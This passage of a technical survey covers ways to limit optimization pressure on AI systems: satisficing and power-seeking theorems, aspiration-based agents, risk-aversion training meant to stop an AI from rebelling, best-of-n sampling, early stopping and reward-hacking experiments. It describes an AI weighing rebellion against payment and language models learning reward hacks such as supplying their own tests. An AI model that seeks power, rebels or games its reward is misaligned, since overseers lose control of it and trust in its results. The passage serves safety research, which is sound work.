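A satisficer that never modifies itself still has to choose among the options that meet its threshold. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli study one that chooses uniformly at random. Their theorem compares a small set of options, A, with a larger set, B, that contains n copies of A. A copy is a set that becomes A when certain outcomes are swapped, and these swaps must leave the full set of options unchanged. Any utility function can be reordered by assigning the same values to different outcomes. Among all the versions this produces, at least n times as many make the satisficer more likely to choose from B than from A as do the reverse.

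The Pac-Man example has three outcomes. If one is in A and two are in B, the utilities are 10, 5 and 0, and the threshold is 3, there are six ways to assign the utilities. In the two where A's outcome is worth 0, the satisficer always chooses from B. In the other four, A's outcome and one of B's both meet the threshold, so the satisficer is equally likely to choose either. No assignment makes it more likely to choose from A than from B. A maximizer would choose from B in four cases and from A in two.

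This matters for safety because an agent that keeps running can usually reach many more outcomes than one that has stopped. In Pac-Man, for instance, an agent that stays alive can reach far more of the game. A threshold alone does not remove the resulting tendency to keep options open.

However, the theorem can't show that satisficing is worse than other limits, because Turner and Tadepalli prove the same kind of result for best-of-n choice, for quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, and even for agents that minimize utility. The theorem also counts utility functions, but training does not pick one at random, and a trained satisficer might not choose uniformly among acceptable options.

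### Aiming at a target with a known model

Some researchers have tried to build agents with aspirations instead of thresholds. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes an algorithm that keeps the expected totals of several quantities within a target set, without ever combining them into a single score to maximize. For example, a user might ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, at no more than one euro each.

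The difficulty is carrying a target from one step to the next. Suppose an agent should earn 10 points on average, and its first action is equally likely to earn 15 points or 1. If it subtracts what it has earned from its target, then after earning 15 it needs −5 more, which is impossible, so it finishes with 15. After earning 1, it needs 9 more and finishes with 10. Its average is therefore 12.5. To average 10, it would have to plan to finish with only 5 after earning 1, to make up for the surplus when it earns 15.

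Dima and colleagues' algorithm does this kind of planning by working backwards from the end of the task to find which totals are achievable from each state. At every step, it chooses a probability and a target for each action so that the targets average out to something within the current target set. Once the next state is known, the algorithm shifts the target set and, if necessary, shrinks it to fit what is achievable from there. Calculating the achievable totals exactly would be too complex, so the algorithm approximates them with simple geometric shapes built from a few reference policies.

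If the initial target overlaps the first of these shapes, the algorithm is guaranteed to meet the target on average. Many choices of action can meet the same target, so the designers can favour cautious ones. With a maximizer, they can do this only when several actions tie for best.

The guarantee assumes a finite number of states, known probabilities for every transition, an agent that always knows which state it is in, and a task that never returns to an earlier state. It also covers only the average result, so an agent could meet its target with a mix of very good and very bad results unless the designers add other criteria.

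### Learning to hit a target

Dima and colleagues state that their algorithm is straightforward to adapt to learning. An earlier attempt at a learning agent of this kind had run into problems. In 2023 an intern supervised by Jobst Heitzig, one of Dima's co-authors, adapted Q-learning to pursue aspirations. Ordinary Q-learning estimates how much total reward will follow each action in each state and favours the action with the highest estimate. Deep Q-learning uses a neural network to make these estimates.

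The simplest of the intern's agents aimed, at every step, for a value a fixed fraction λ of the way from the lowest estimate to the highest. This worked predictably in *bandits*, tasks like choosing among slot machines, where a choice affects the reward but not the next state. The average total rose in a straight line with λ. In a small task where the first choice also affected the next state, the average total was 20λ². Setting λ to one half gave 5 points out of a possible 20, though designers might have expected 10. In general, designers could not tell from λ how close the agent would come to maximizing.

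The next version started with a target total and updated it using a method called aspiration rescaling. The agent learned three estimates for each action: the total it expected to earn, an upper bound and a lower bound. After each action, it set the new target at the same relative position between the new bounds that the old one had held between the old bounds. The intern proved that targets updated this way stay consistent if the estimates are right. In experiments, the approach showed promise in bandits but fell short in more complex settings. The cruder method of subtracting earned reward from the target gave more stable results, despite its known flaw.

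The main problem was that rescaling needs accurate value estimates, whereas ordinary Q-learning only needs to rank the best action first. Suppose two actions are worth 4 and 10 points and the target is 7. An agent with accurate estimates picks each action half the time, averaging 7. If its estimates are half the true values, 2 and 5, the target looks out of reach, so it always takes the better action and earns 10. An ordinary Q-learner with the same estimates would also take the 10-point action, which is correct because its goal is to maximize points.

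The intern's agents did underestimate values early in training, which pushed them toward maximizing actions. As they explored less, they got stuck with poor strategies. The three estimates and the policy also depended on one another, so an error in one could cause errors in the others.

A later version trained the bounds separately. After 100,000 training steps, the two agents that supplied the bounds had settled into their final behaviour but still underestimated its value. With a million steps, rescaling caught up with simple subtraction in a bandit task and a boat-racing game, though the agent still did badly on an empty grid.

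Whether an aspiration agent overestimates or underestimates the reward from its actions matters more for safety than the size of the error. An agent that underestimates it starts to behave like the maximizer its designers wanted to avoid.

### Language models with bounded targets

People can tell a language model that a quantity has a target. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2026) tested how well two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, kept to such targets in four text simulations. Each run lasted 100 steps, with ten runs per model. At every step the model received the rules, its current state and the full history of its actions and rewards, and replied with one or two whole numbers.

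In one simulation, two models each chose how much to eat to keep an internal level near a target while random events moved the level up and down. A model gained one point per unit eaten, but if the level was more than ten units from the target, the model lost ten points for every unit of distance. Both mostly succeeded.

When they had to manage two independent levels, both models sometimes pushed one far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to target for 41 steps and then began to overfeed the second. That level was 37 units too high by step 51 and 227 too high at the end. In another run, the model consumed growing amounts. At step 97 it consumed 315 units and left the level 10,342 above target, which earned it 315 points and a penalty of 103,420.

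An agent that was maximizing its total reward would not have done this, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose designed the simulations so that the behaviour they wanted also earned the most reward. They offer several possible explanations for the failures, including that the models may have copied the pattern of their own recent actions or fallen back on a general assumption that more is better. The experiment can't distinguish between these, and only the second would mean that the models were optimizing in any ordinary sense.

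In a simulation with diminishing returns, the model could add up to ten units per step to two stocks, which began at 110 and 120. The rewards favoured keeping them balanced. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave everything to the first stock from step 11 onward and finished with 1,076 and 154. Adding a sentence to the instructions about the benefits of balance improved performance, but GPT-4o mini still finished one run with 125 and 1,105.

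Pihlakas and Kuriakose present selected failures and don't report how often they occurred. They also instructed the models to "optimise for the best rewards", which may have encouraged maximization. Both models are far behind the best of late 2026, and neither had special training to hold a quantity at a target.

### Training risk aversion

Forethought's proposal to train AIs to be risk-averse has a similar purpose to satisficing but works differently. A risk-averse agent always prefers more resources to less, however little value each extra unit adds. The proposal's main example gives wealth of w dollars a utility of

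u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

This agent takes a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100, whereas a satisficer that requires an expected payoff of at least $30 would accept either. Risk aversion can also make an AI's cooperation cheap to buy. Suppose such an AI believes that rebelling has a 50 percent chance of winning it almost unlimited resources, and that there is a 51 percent chance people will honour a promise to pay it for cooperating. An offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. A satisficer could still rebel if rebellion met its threshold.

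Armstrong's argument gives this agent no reason to change, because it is already an expected-utility maximizer. Forethought argues that its preferences are probably reflectively stable, since they satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice. But the agent shares a weakness with the capped paperclip maker. Because its utility can never exceed 1, it still values small increases in the probability of success. If it thinks rebellion would succeed with probability 0.999 and payment would arrive with probability 0.99, no payment is large enough to dissuade it from rebelling.

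Developers also can't safely let an AI practise on real opportunities to seize power, so they have to train it on small gambles and hope that the caution carries over. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then giving it hypothetical gambles with astronomically large prizes. The safe option, labelled "Cooperate", offered a higher probability of a moderate payoff, while the risky one offered a lower probability of a far larger payoff.

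| Method | What it does | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|---|
| No risk-aversion training | Leaves the model as it was | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trains the model to imitate worked answers | About 70% |
| Tie training | Does the same, but includes questions with equally good options | About 70% |
| Direct preference optimization | Trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
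| Activation steering | Adds a fixed vector to the network's internal activity as it runs | 39% |

The learned caution carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, and Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models. But even the best versions of Qwen3-8B took the risky option about a third of the time at the highest stakes, which is far too often for a safeguard against takeover. Judging answers proved easier than producing them, with a separate model trained to score answers ranking risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives 99.6 percent of the time.

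The models may have learned the format of the questions along with the attitude to risk. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by describing risk aversion as part of a model's character. They wrote first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and put them in the prompt of a frozen copy of each model. They then trained the original to match that copy's responses in 960 open-ended situations, none of which used the test's menus of numbered odds.

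Character-trained models and models trained directly on the test's format both answered new versions of the questions, which hid the decision inside a larger task, required a tool call, replaced numbers with words such as "likely", or removed the menu. On these, the best character-trained versions of two Qwen models made the intended choice 90 and 95 percent of the time on average, compared with 46 to 57 percent for the versions trained on the original format. When the menu was removed, the format-trained models often answered in their training template and put the whole budget into the gamble.

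On two Gemma models, training on the original format worked as well or better. The larger character-trained Gemma model was also too cautious on every question designed to test whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. Dhoot and colleagues found that character training also unintentionally increased all four models' preference for short-term rewards.

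## How much pressure does best-of-n sampling apply?

Best-of-n sampling generates n outputs and keeps the one that scores highest. The number n limits how far the results can depart from the base policy. This limit operates outside the network, whereas a satisficer or a risk-averse model has to learn its restraint in training. But the limit weakens when developers train a network to imitate the selected outputs.

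### The distribution of the winners

Suppose that proxy rewards vary continuously, so ties never occur. Give each output a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base policy's outputs that score lower. A single draw from the base policy is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n independent draws has a rank below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ. The density of the winner's rank is the derivative of that probability:

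p(u) = n·uⁿ⁻¹.

The base policy's density is 1 at every rank, so n·uⁿ⁻¹ is also the factor by which best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output at rank u. It reaches its maximum, n, at the very top of the ranking. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners. Since ln u averages −1/n under this density,

KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16 this gives 2.773 − 0.938, or 1.84 nats. For n = 1,000 it gives 6.908 − 0.999, or 5.91 nats.

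The ratio cap of n holds even when scores tie. This is because the winner must be one of the n draws, and the chance that a given output appears among them is at most n times its base probability. The same bound applies to any category of outputs, so best-of-100 limits the probability of a rare disaster as tightly as a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does.

The KL formula is less general. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound, although many researchers had treated it as exact. If a base policy gives only two answers, each half the time, best-of-n can at most always pick the better one, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula is nearly exact when the n draws are unlikely to repeat an output, as is usual with long written answers.

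### Comparison with a quantilizer

A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same ratio cap as best-of-n, but it samples only from the top 1/n of outputs and doesn't favor the higher-scoring ones among them. Best-of-16 returns an output from outside the top sixteenth 36 percent of the time.

| Method | Ratio cap | KL divergence (nats) | Average rank of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
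| Quantilizer, q = 1/16 | 16 | 2.77 | 96.9% |
| Quantilizer, q ≈ 0.16 | 6.3 | 1.84 | 92.0% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.90% |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/1,000 | 1,000 | 6.91 | 99.95% |

A quantilizer with the same ratio cap as best-of-16 produces higher-ranked outputs. If the two are matched on KL divergence instead, best-of-16's outputs rank higher, but its ratio cap is two and a half times the quantilizer's. Designers who worry about a single disastrous output therefore have reason to prefer the quantilizer.

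Each additional sample raises the ratio cap of best-of-n. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) analyses an approximate quantilizer with q = 1/M, which picks at random from the top N/M of N outputs. But the ratio cap of this quantilizer stays at M however large N becomes, and more samples only bring it closer to the exact quantilizer.

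Sriraman and Block judge both methods by *win rate*, meaning how often the chosen output has a higher true reward than one drawn from the base policy. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n has a worst-case win-rate guarantee close to the best possible for any method based on sampling and scoring. But win rate is a weak standard for safety, because a disastrous output counts as one lost comparison, the same as a slightly worse one.

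### Why true reward can rise and then fall

Best-of-n sampling is subject to the *winner's curse*, in which the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. An output can score highest because it is good or because the proxy overrates it, and a larger n selects more strongly for both.

Overrating alone doesn't make true reward fall. Suppose the proxy reward is the sum of the true reward and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same spread. The winner's true reward is then, on average, half as far above the base average as its proxy reward. Going from n = 16 to n = 1,000 raises the winner's average proxy reward from 2.5 to 4.6 standard deviations of true reward above the base average, and its average true reward from about 1.2 to 2.3.

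True reward falls when the proxy's worst errors are concentrated at the top of its ranking. Suppose that true reward equals proxy rank for the bottom 99 percent of outputs and is zero for the top 1 percent. The average true reward of best-of-n is then n/(n + 1) × 0.99ⁿ⁺¹.

| n | Average proxy rank | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
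| 100 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.00004 |

Increasing n at first mostly replaces mediocre outputs with good ones, but eventually it mostly replaces good outputs with worthless ones. An exact quantilizer with q = 0.1 would average 0.85 here, because only a tenth of its outputs would come from the worthless group.

A larger reward model does not necessarily prevent accuracy from falling as n increases. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which the language model and the reward model each had 8 billion parameters. As n rose toward 48, the proxy reward kept rising while accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, declined.

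### Choosing when to stop

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that as n grows, average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. It can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Khalaf and colleagues call reward hacking inevitable, but their theorem doesn't rule out steady improvement.

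The theorem as stated covers any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. Suppose that true reward is 1 for outputs between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy reward and for those in the top 0.1 percent, and 0 for all others. Average true reward then rises from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at n = 45 and rises again to 0.95 at n = 3,000. The conclusion holds if true reward itself changes direction at most once as proxy rank increases, as in the example with the worthless top 1 percent.

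Khalaf and colleagues also study two variants of best-of-n. *Soft best-of-n* draws n outputs and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is the output's proxy reward. Setting λ to 0 ignores the proxy, and a very large λ reproduces ordinary best-of-n. *Best-of-Poisson*, which they introduce, draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. Its ratio cap is μ + 1, which is also its average number of samples. When proxy rewards are evenly spread, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the minimum possible for the same average proxy reward.

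Their tuning algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the setting at which a small increase would neither raise nor lower average true reward. For best-of-n, it converts proxy rewards to ranks and solves

∫₀¹ r(u)·(1 + n ln u)·uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

where r(u) is the true reward at rank u. In the example with the worthless top 1 percent, the solution is n = 9.49, which rounds to 9. (The true rewards at 9 and 10 are equal.) If the curve turns more than once, however, a solution may be only a local peak, or even a low point.

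HedgeTune needs a set of outputs with both proxy and true rewards, but not access to the language model. Developers rarely have true rewards, so they may have to use a slower, more expensive reward model or another language model as a judge. They only need to collect these scores once, but a small set provides little information about large values of n. In best-of-1,000 sampling, 63 percent of winners come from the top 0.1 percent of the base distribution, and a calibration set of 1,000 outputs would contain about one output from that region.

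Khalaf and colleagues tested the methods on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, using 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. A reward model trained on human preferences supplied the "true" rewards. Much smaller proxy models learned to imitate it from preference labels, and for some of them a quarter of the labels were wrong. Where true reward rose and then fell, tuning n or λ found the setting where it peaked. In an artificial test where the proxy was inaccurate only for the top 5 percent of outputs, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached roughly 50.

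### Coverage and pessimism

The necessary n depends on how often the base policy produces good outputs. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure this with *coverage*, which is the ratio of a better policy's probability to the base policy's, averaged over the better policy's outputs. If 1 percent of the base policy's answers are correct, a policy that gives only those answers has a coverage coefficient of 100. A hundred samples from the base policy would include no correct answer 37 percent of the time.

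Let C be the coverage coefficient and ε the proxy's root-mean-square error on the base policy's outputs. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues show that best-of-n falls short of the better policy by at most about

C/n + √n·ε.

The first term is the risk of not drawing a good enough output, and it shrinks as n grows. The second term comes from the ratio cap. Best-of-n sampling makes no output more than n times as likely, so the mean squared error can grow by a factor of at most n, and the average error is at most √n·ε.

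No method that only samples and scores can guarantee a shortfall much below √C·ε. Best-of-n can leave a larger shortfall, even with the best n. If C is close to 1 and ε is 0.01, √C·ε is about 0.01, but the worst-case shortfall with the best n is about 0.05.

Huang and colleagues' alternative, *inference-time pessimism*, reaches the target with the right settings. It draws a batch of outputs and uses their proxy rewards to calculate a threshold. It then considers sampled outputs one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to how far its proxy reward exceeds the threshold. The probability ratio therefore rises linearly above the threshold instead of jumping there, as a quantilizer's does. A separate parameter, β, sets the slope and keeps the ratio cap at roughly 1/β, so drawing more samples does not weaken the guarantee.

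The experiment tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with the small language model Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 samples per question. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single sample.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | Inference-time pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
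| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Pessimism helped most with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two largest. The comparison also favours pessimism, since Huang and colleagues chose the best β for it but fixed n at one very large value for best-of-n. They note that, in theory, best-of-n with a well-tuned n is near-optimal when answers are simply right or wrong, as they are here.

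### Penalizing unfamiliar outputs

A limit on the whole distribution restricts unusual outputs even when they are good. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead lower the scores of individual outputs that look unfamiliar. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses from the base policy. Its predictions are worse on unfamiliar responses, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the proxy reward before choosing the highest-scoring response.

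They trained this network only on GSM8K questions, then tested the method on GSM8K and two harder problem sets, using a 3-billion-parameter language model and the OASST reward model. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Test | Proxy reward only | Proxy reward with penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
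| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

Best-of-512 has the same ratio cap and a KL divergence of about 5.24 nats with or without the penalty. The penalty still changed accuracy on GSM8K by nearly ten percentage points, because it affects which outputs are selected.

Ignoring the proxy worked best on the two harder tests, which suggests that much of the benefit there came from dropping a bad reward model. Familiarity is also an imperfect guide to quality. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the penalty favours a response partly because it follows the requested answer format. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) warns that cautious methods can miss outstanding answers when the proxy is informative, and argues that the right amount of caution depends partly on how proxy rewards are distributed.

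### Training a network to imitate the winners

A network trained to produce the winners directly doesn't need to draw n samples for every answer. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains such a network to imitate sampled winners, and also uses reinforcement learning to reward outputs that rank well among the base policy's outputs. The target is the best-of-n distribution, which is also the exact solution of a KL-penalized training problem. In that problem, the reward is the logarithm of an output's rank and the penalty has weight 1/(n − 1).

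A network would keep the ratio cap of n if it matched the target perfectly, but with an approximate match it may exceed the cap because, like Carey's trained quantilizers, it can make some rare outputs far too common.

Reward hacks among the winners can also affect later training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes models trained on about 15,600 sample solutions, 1.2 percent of which showed reward hacking. This greatly increased hacking in many of the models during later reinforcement learning. Among those with 7 to 8 billion parameters, only Llama 3.1 8B kept a hacking rate near zero. The samples were not best-of-n winners, but winners chosen by a flawed proxy could easily include as large a share of hacks.

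### Repeated rounds

The ratio cap multiplies when developers repeat the process. Suppose a network learns the best-of-16 distribution perfectly, and developers then apply best-of-16 to its outputs with the same proxy. Relative to the original policy, the result is best-of-256, with a ratio cap of 256 (16 × 16) and a KL divergence of 4.55 nats.

Adding up the KL divergence of each round would underestimate the total. The sum for two rounds of best-of-16 is only 3.67 nats. Ten rounds of best-of-2, at 0.19 nats each, sum to 1.93 nats, but together they are equivalent to best-of-1,024, which is 5.93 nats from the original policy. In the example with the worthless top 1 percent, one round of best-of-10 gives the highest possible average true reward, 0.81, and a second round cuts it to 0.36.

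Sessa and colleagues use this multiplication deliberately. In an experiment on summarizing news articles, networks trained once toward best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 soon stopped improving in proxy reward. Networks trained repeatedly toward the best-of-2 or best-of-4 version of their own recent outputs kept improving while moving further from the original policy. Google used a version of this method to train its Gemma 1.1 models. Developers don't have to choose n in advance, which Sessa and colleagues count as an advantage, but n also no longer limits the total pressure. Their plots show the proxy reward used in training, so they don't show where true reward would have peaked.

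Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models in a similar way. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the largest model generated several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and developers fine-tuned the largest model on the selected answers. In each new round, the answers came from the most recent model. The smaller models were also trained on the largest model's selected answers, so even a single round did not limit how far they could move from their own earlier behaviour.

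Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) study repeated rounds of this kind in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In their setup, a chooser picks one of K outputs, favouring those with higher reward but not always taking the best, and the next model trains only on the chosen outputs. No output's probability can rise by more than a factor of K in one round, but they prove that after enough rounds, almost all the probability is on the highest-reward outputs that the original model could produce. In one experiment, they started with an image generator that produced ten kinds of image, then rewarded images that a classifier labelled as aeroplanes. Within ten rounds, the generator was producing almost nothing else.

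Mixing original data into every round can keep the total KL divergence from the original distribution bounded. Suppose each round uses λ chosen outputs for every original example, and each output is chosen from K samples. If λ is less than 1/(K − 1), Ferbach and colleagues prove that the divergence never exceeds −ln(1 − λ(K − 1)), no matter how many rounds follow. With K = 4 and one chosen output for every four original examples, the limit is 1.39 nats, and no output ever becomes more than 4 times as likely as it was originally.

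The rounds are less dangerous if developers also improve the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) estimates that splitting training into k rounds, with a fresh reward model each time, raises true reward by an amount proportional to ln k if the total distance from the base policy is held fixed. In simulations from *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), over-optimization shrank as the reward models improved, but the gains began to level off after three rounds. Restarting from the base policy each time was the most robust approach, although it left the policy less room to improve. For best-of-n, drawing every round's samples from the original base policy would keep the ratio cap at n.

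## Can stopping training early prevent over-optimization?

Early stopping limits how long training runs without changing the training method. It relies on the fact that true reward often rises for a while before it falls, a pattern that also appears in best-of-n sampling. Developers who stop near the peak keep most of the gain and avoid the decline, but they need a way to tell where the peak is.

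### How true reward rises and falls

Most later work on this problem builds on *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. Because human ratings are expensive, they replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

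Two formulas fitted the gain in true reward, with d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Roughly, α describes how fast true reward rises, and β describes how strongly over-optimization reduces it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

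True reward peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. It falls back to its starting level at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and about 2.7 times for reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to training time. Developers who know α and β can therefore use the second formula to estimate when to stop.

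Larger proxy models had a lower β, while α for reinforcement learning hardly changed, so true reward peaked later and higher. With α = 1, for example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79. On curves this smooth, stopping somewhat late loses little true reward. Developers who stopped at 20 nats when β was really 0.5 would still get 1.12, or 82 percent of the maximum.

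Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training on four times as much data helped substantially, but making four passes through the same data did not. The language model's size mattered less than expected. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

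Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping. It made the true reward level off sooner, but at any given distance from the starting policy, the true reward was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

The reinforcement-learning formula also describes other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for true reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve.

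However, using a gold reward model in place of people makes the problem easier, because it leaves out any mismatch between the labels raters give and what they want. Gao and colleagues also expected that their curves might not hold once models could deliberately manipulate the proxy.

### A stopping rule with a guarantee

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a stopping rule from geometry, without fitting a curve. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies define a point in a high-dimensional space. The points that policies can produce form a solid with flat faces, and its corners represent policies that never randomize.

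Expected reward is the sum of each frequency times its reward, so every reward function corresponds to a direction in this space. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how wrong the proxy is. If the angle is zero, both rewards rank all policies identically.

Training starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. As long as the angle between that direction and the true reward's direction is under 90 degrees, true reward also rises. When training reaches a face, it can only move along that face, and the new direction may lower true reward.

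Suppose the face lies at 70 degrees to the proxy's direction and both rewards are scaled to length 1. Each unit of movement along the face then adds cos 70°, or 0.34, to the proxy reward, whatever the true reward's direction. If the true reward's direction is 30 degrees from the proxy's on the far side, it is 100 degrees from the direction of movement, and true reward falls by 0.17. If it is 30 degrees away on the near side, it is 40 degrees from the direction of movement, and true reward rises by 0.77.

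Karwowski and colleagues assume that designers know an upper bound θ on the angle. Training should then stop before the first move for which

(proxy reward gained) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's reward vector).

Below this threshold, further training would lower at least one possible true reward within θ of the proxy. In the example, 0.34 is less than sin 30° = 0.5, so training stops at the face. With a better proxy, for which θ is 10 degrees, the threshold would be 0.17 and training could continue.

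If θ is an upper bound, the rule guarantees that true reward never falls before training stops. If the proxy gain per unit of distance also shrinks steadily, the stopping point has the best worst-case true reward of any point on the training path. But if θ is too small, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated tasks, such as crossing a grid or avoiding a cliff. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of their experiments, and the rule prevented every one of these drops. However, stopping early lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the type and size of the task. The other experiments had no drop to prevent, so stopping early could only lose reward.

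The rule is based on behaviour, so in principle it applies to a trained network as well as to an explicit decision rule. In practice, designers would have to estimate the frequencies from samples, which Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge may take a lot of resources and be noisy. For a language model, the states include every possible conversation.

### Sudden drops

True reward can be harder to forecast than Gao and colleagues' smooth curves suggest, because it sometimes drops abruptly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine flawed proxies across four simulated environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose management and the Atari game Riverraid. As they made the networks larger, true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of those five cases, the fall was a *phase transition*, in which the agent's behaviour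 changed qualitatively and true reward dropped sharply.

In one traffic task, the proxy was the average speed of all cars and the true goal was a short average commute. Smaller networks learned to merge a car onto the highway, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway moved faster, but the people in the stopped car never arrived.

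These sharp drops appeared as networks grew. When Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer on Riverraid, true reward rose with the proxy at first and then declined. Their results therefore give reason not to reuse a small network's stopping point for a large one, because the large network may find a strategy that the small one never reached.

The obvious warning signs did not work reliably either. Early in training, proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most of the environments, including some where hacking followed. Pan and colleagues also tested detectors that measure how differently a new policy acts from a trusted one. Each detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

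### When hacking sets in

Experiments show that a language model can learn a reward hack quickly. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Prime Intellect trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
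|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

These figures imply that the odds of the word appearing grew by about a quarter at each step for "forgotten" and "midnight", but by an average of under 7 percent for "Tuesday". Because "Tuesday" was rare at first, about four in five batches of 128 stories would have contained no instance of it to reward, which delayed the hack but didn't prevent it.

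The difficulty of the intended task also mattered. In another experiment, the model had to follow several writing rules while a hidden reward favoured the word "silver". When the visible reward required passing every rule, which the model almost never managed, the word appeared in half the responses after 38 steps. Reaching that level took 77 steps when the model could improve gradually. Prime Intellect concludes that hacking becomes dominant when the model has little left to gain from the intended task, either because it has already mastered the task or because the task is too hard.

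In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that how often a model hacks at the start of training does not determine when hacking becomes common. They studied 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes. In one set of problems, the model could supply its own test function and pass it. They define *onset* as the first step at which at least half of the sampled solutions are hacks. Some models that hacked more at the start reached onset later. Sampling more solutions per problem and putting easy problems first both tended to make onset earlier.

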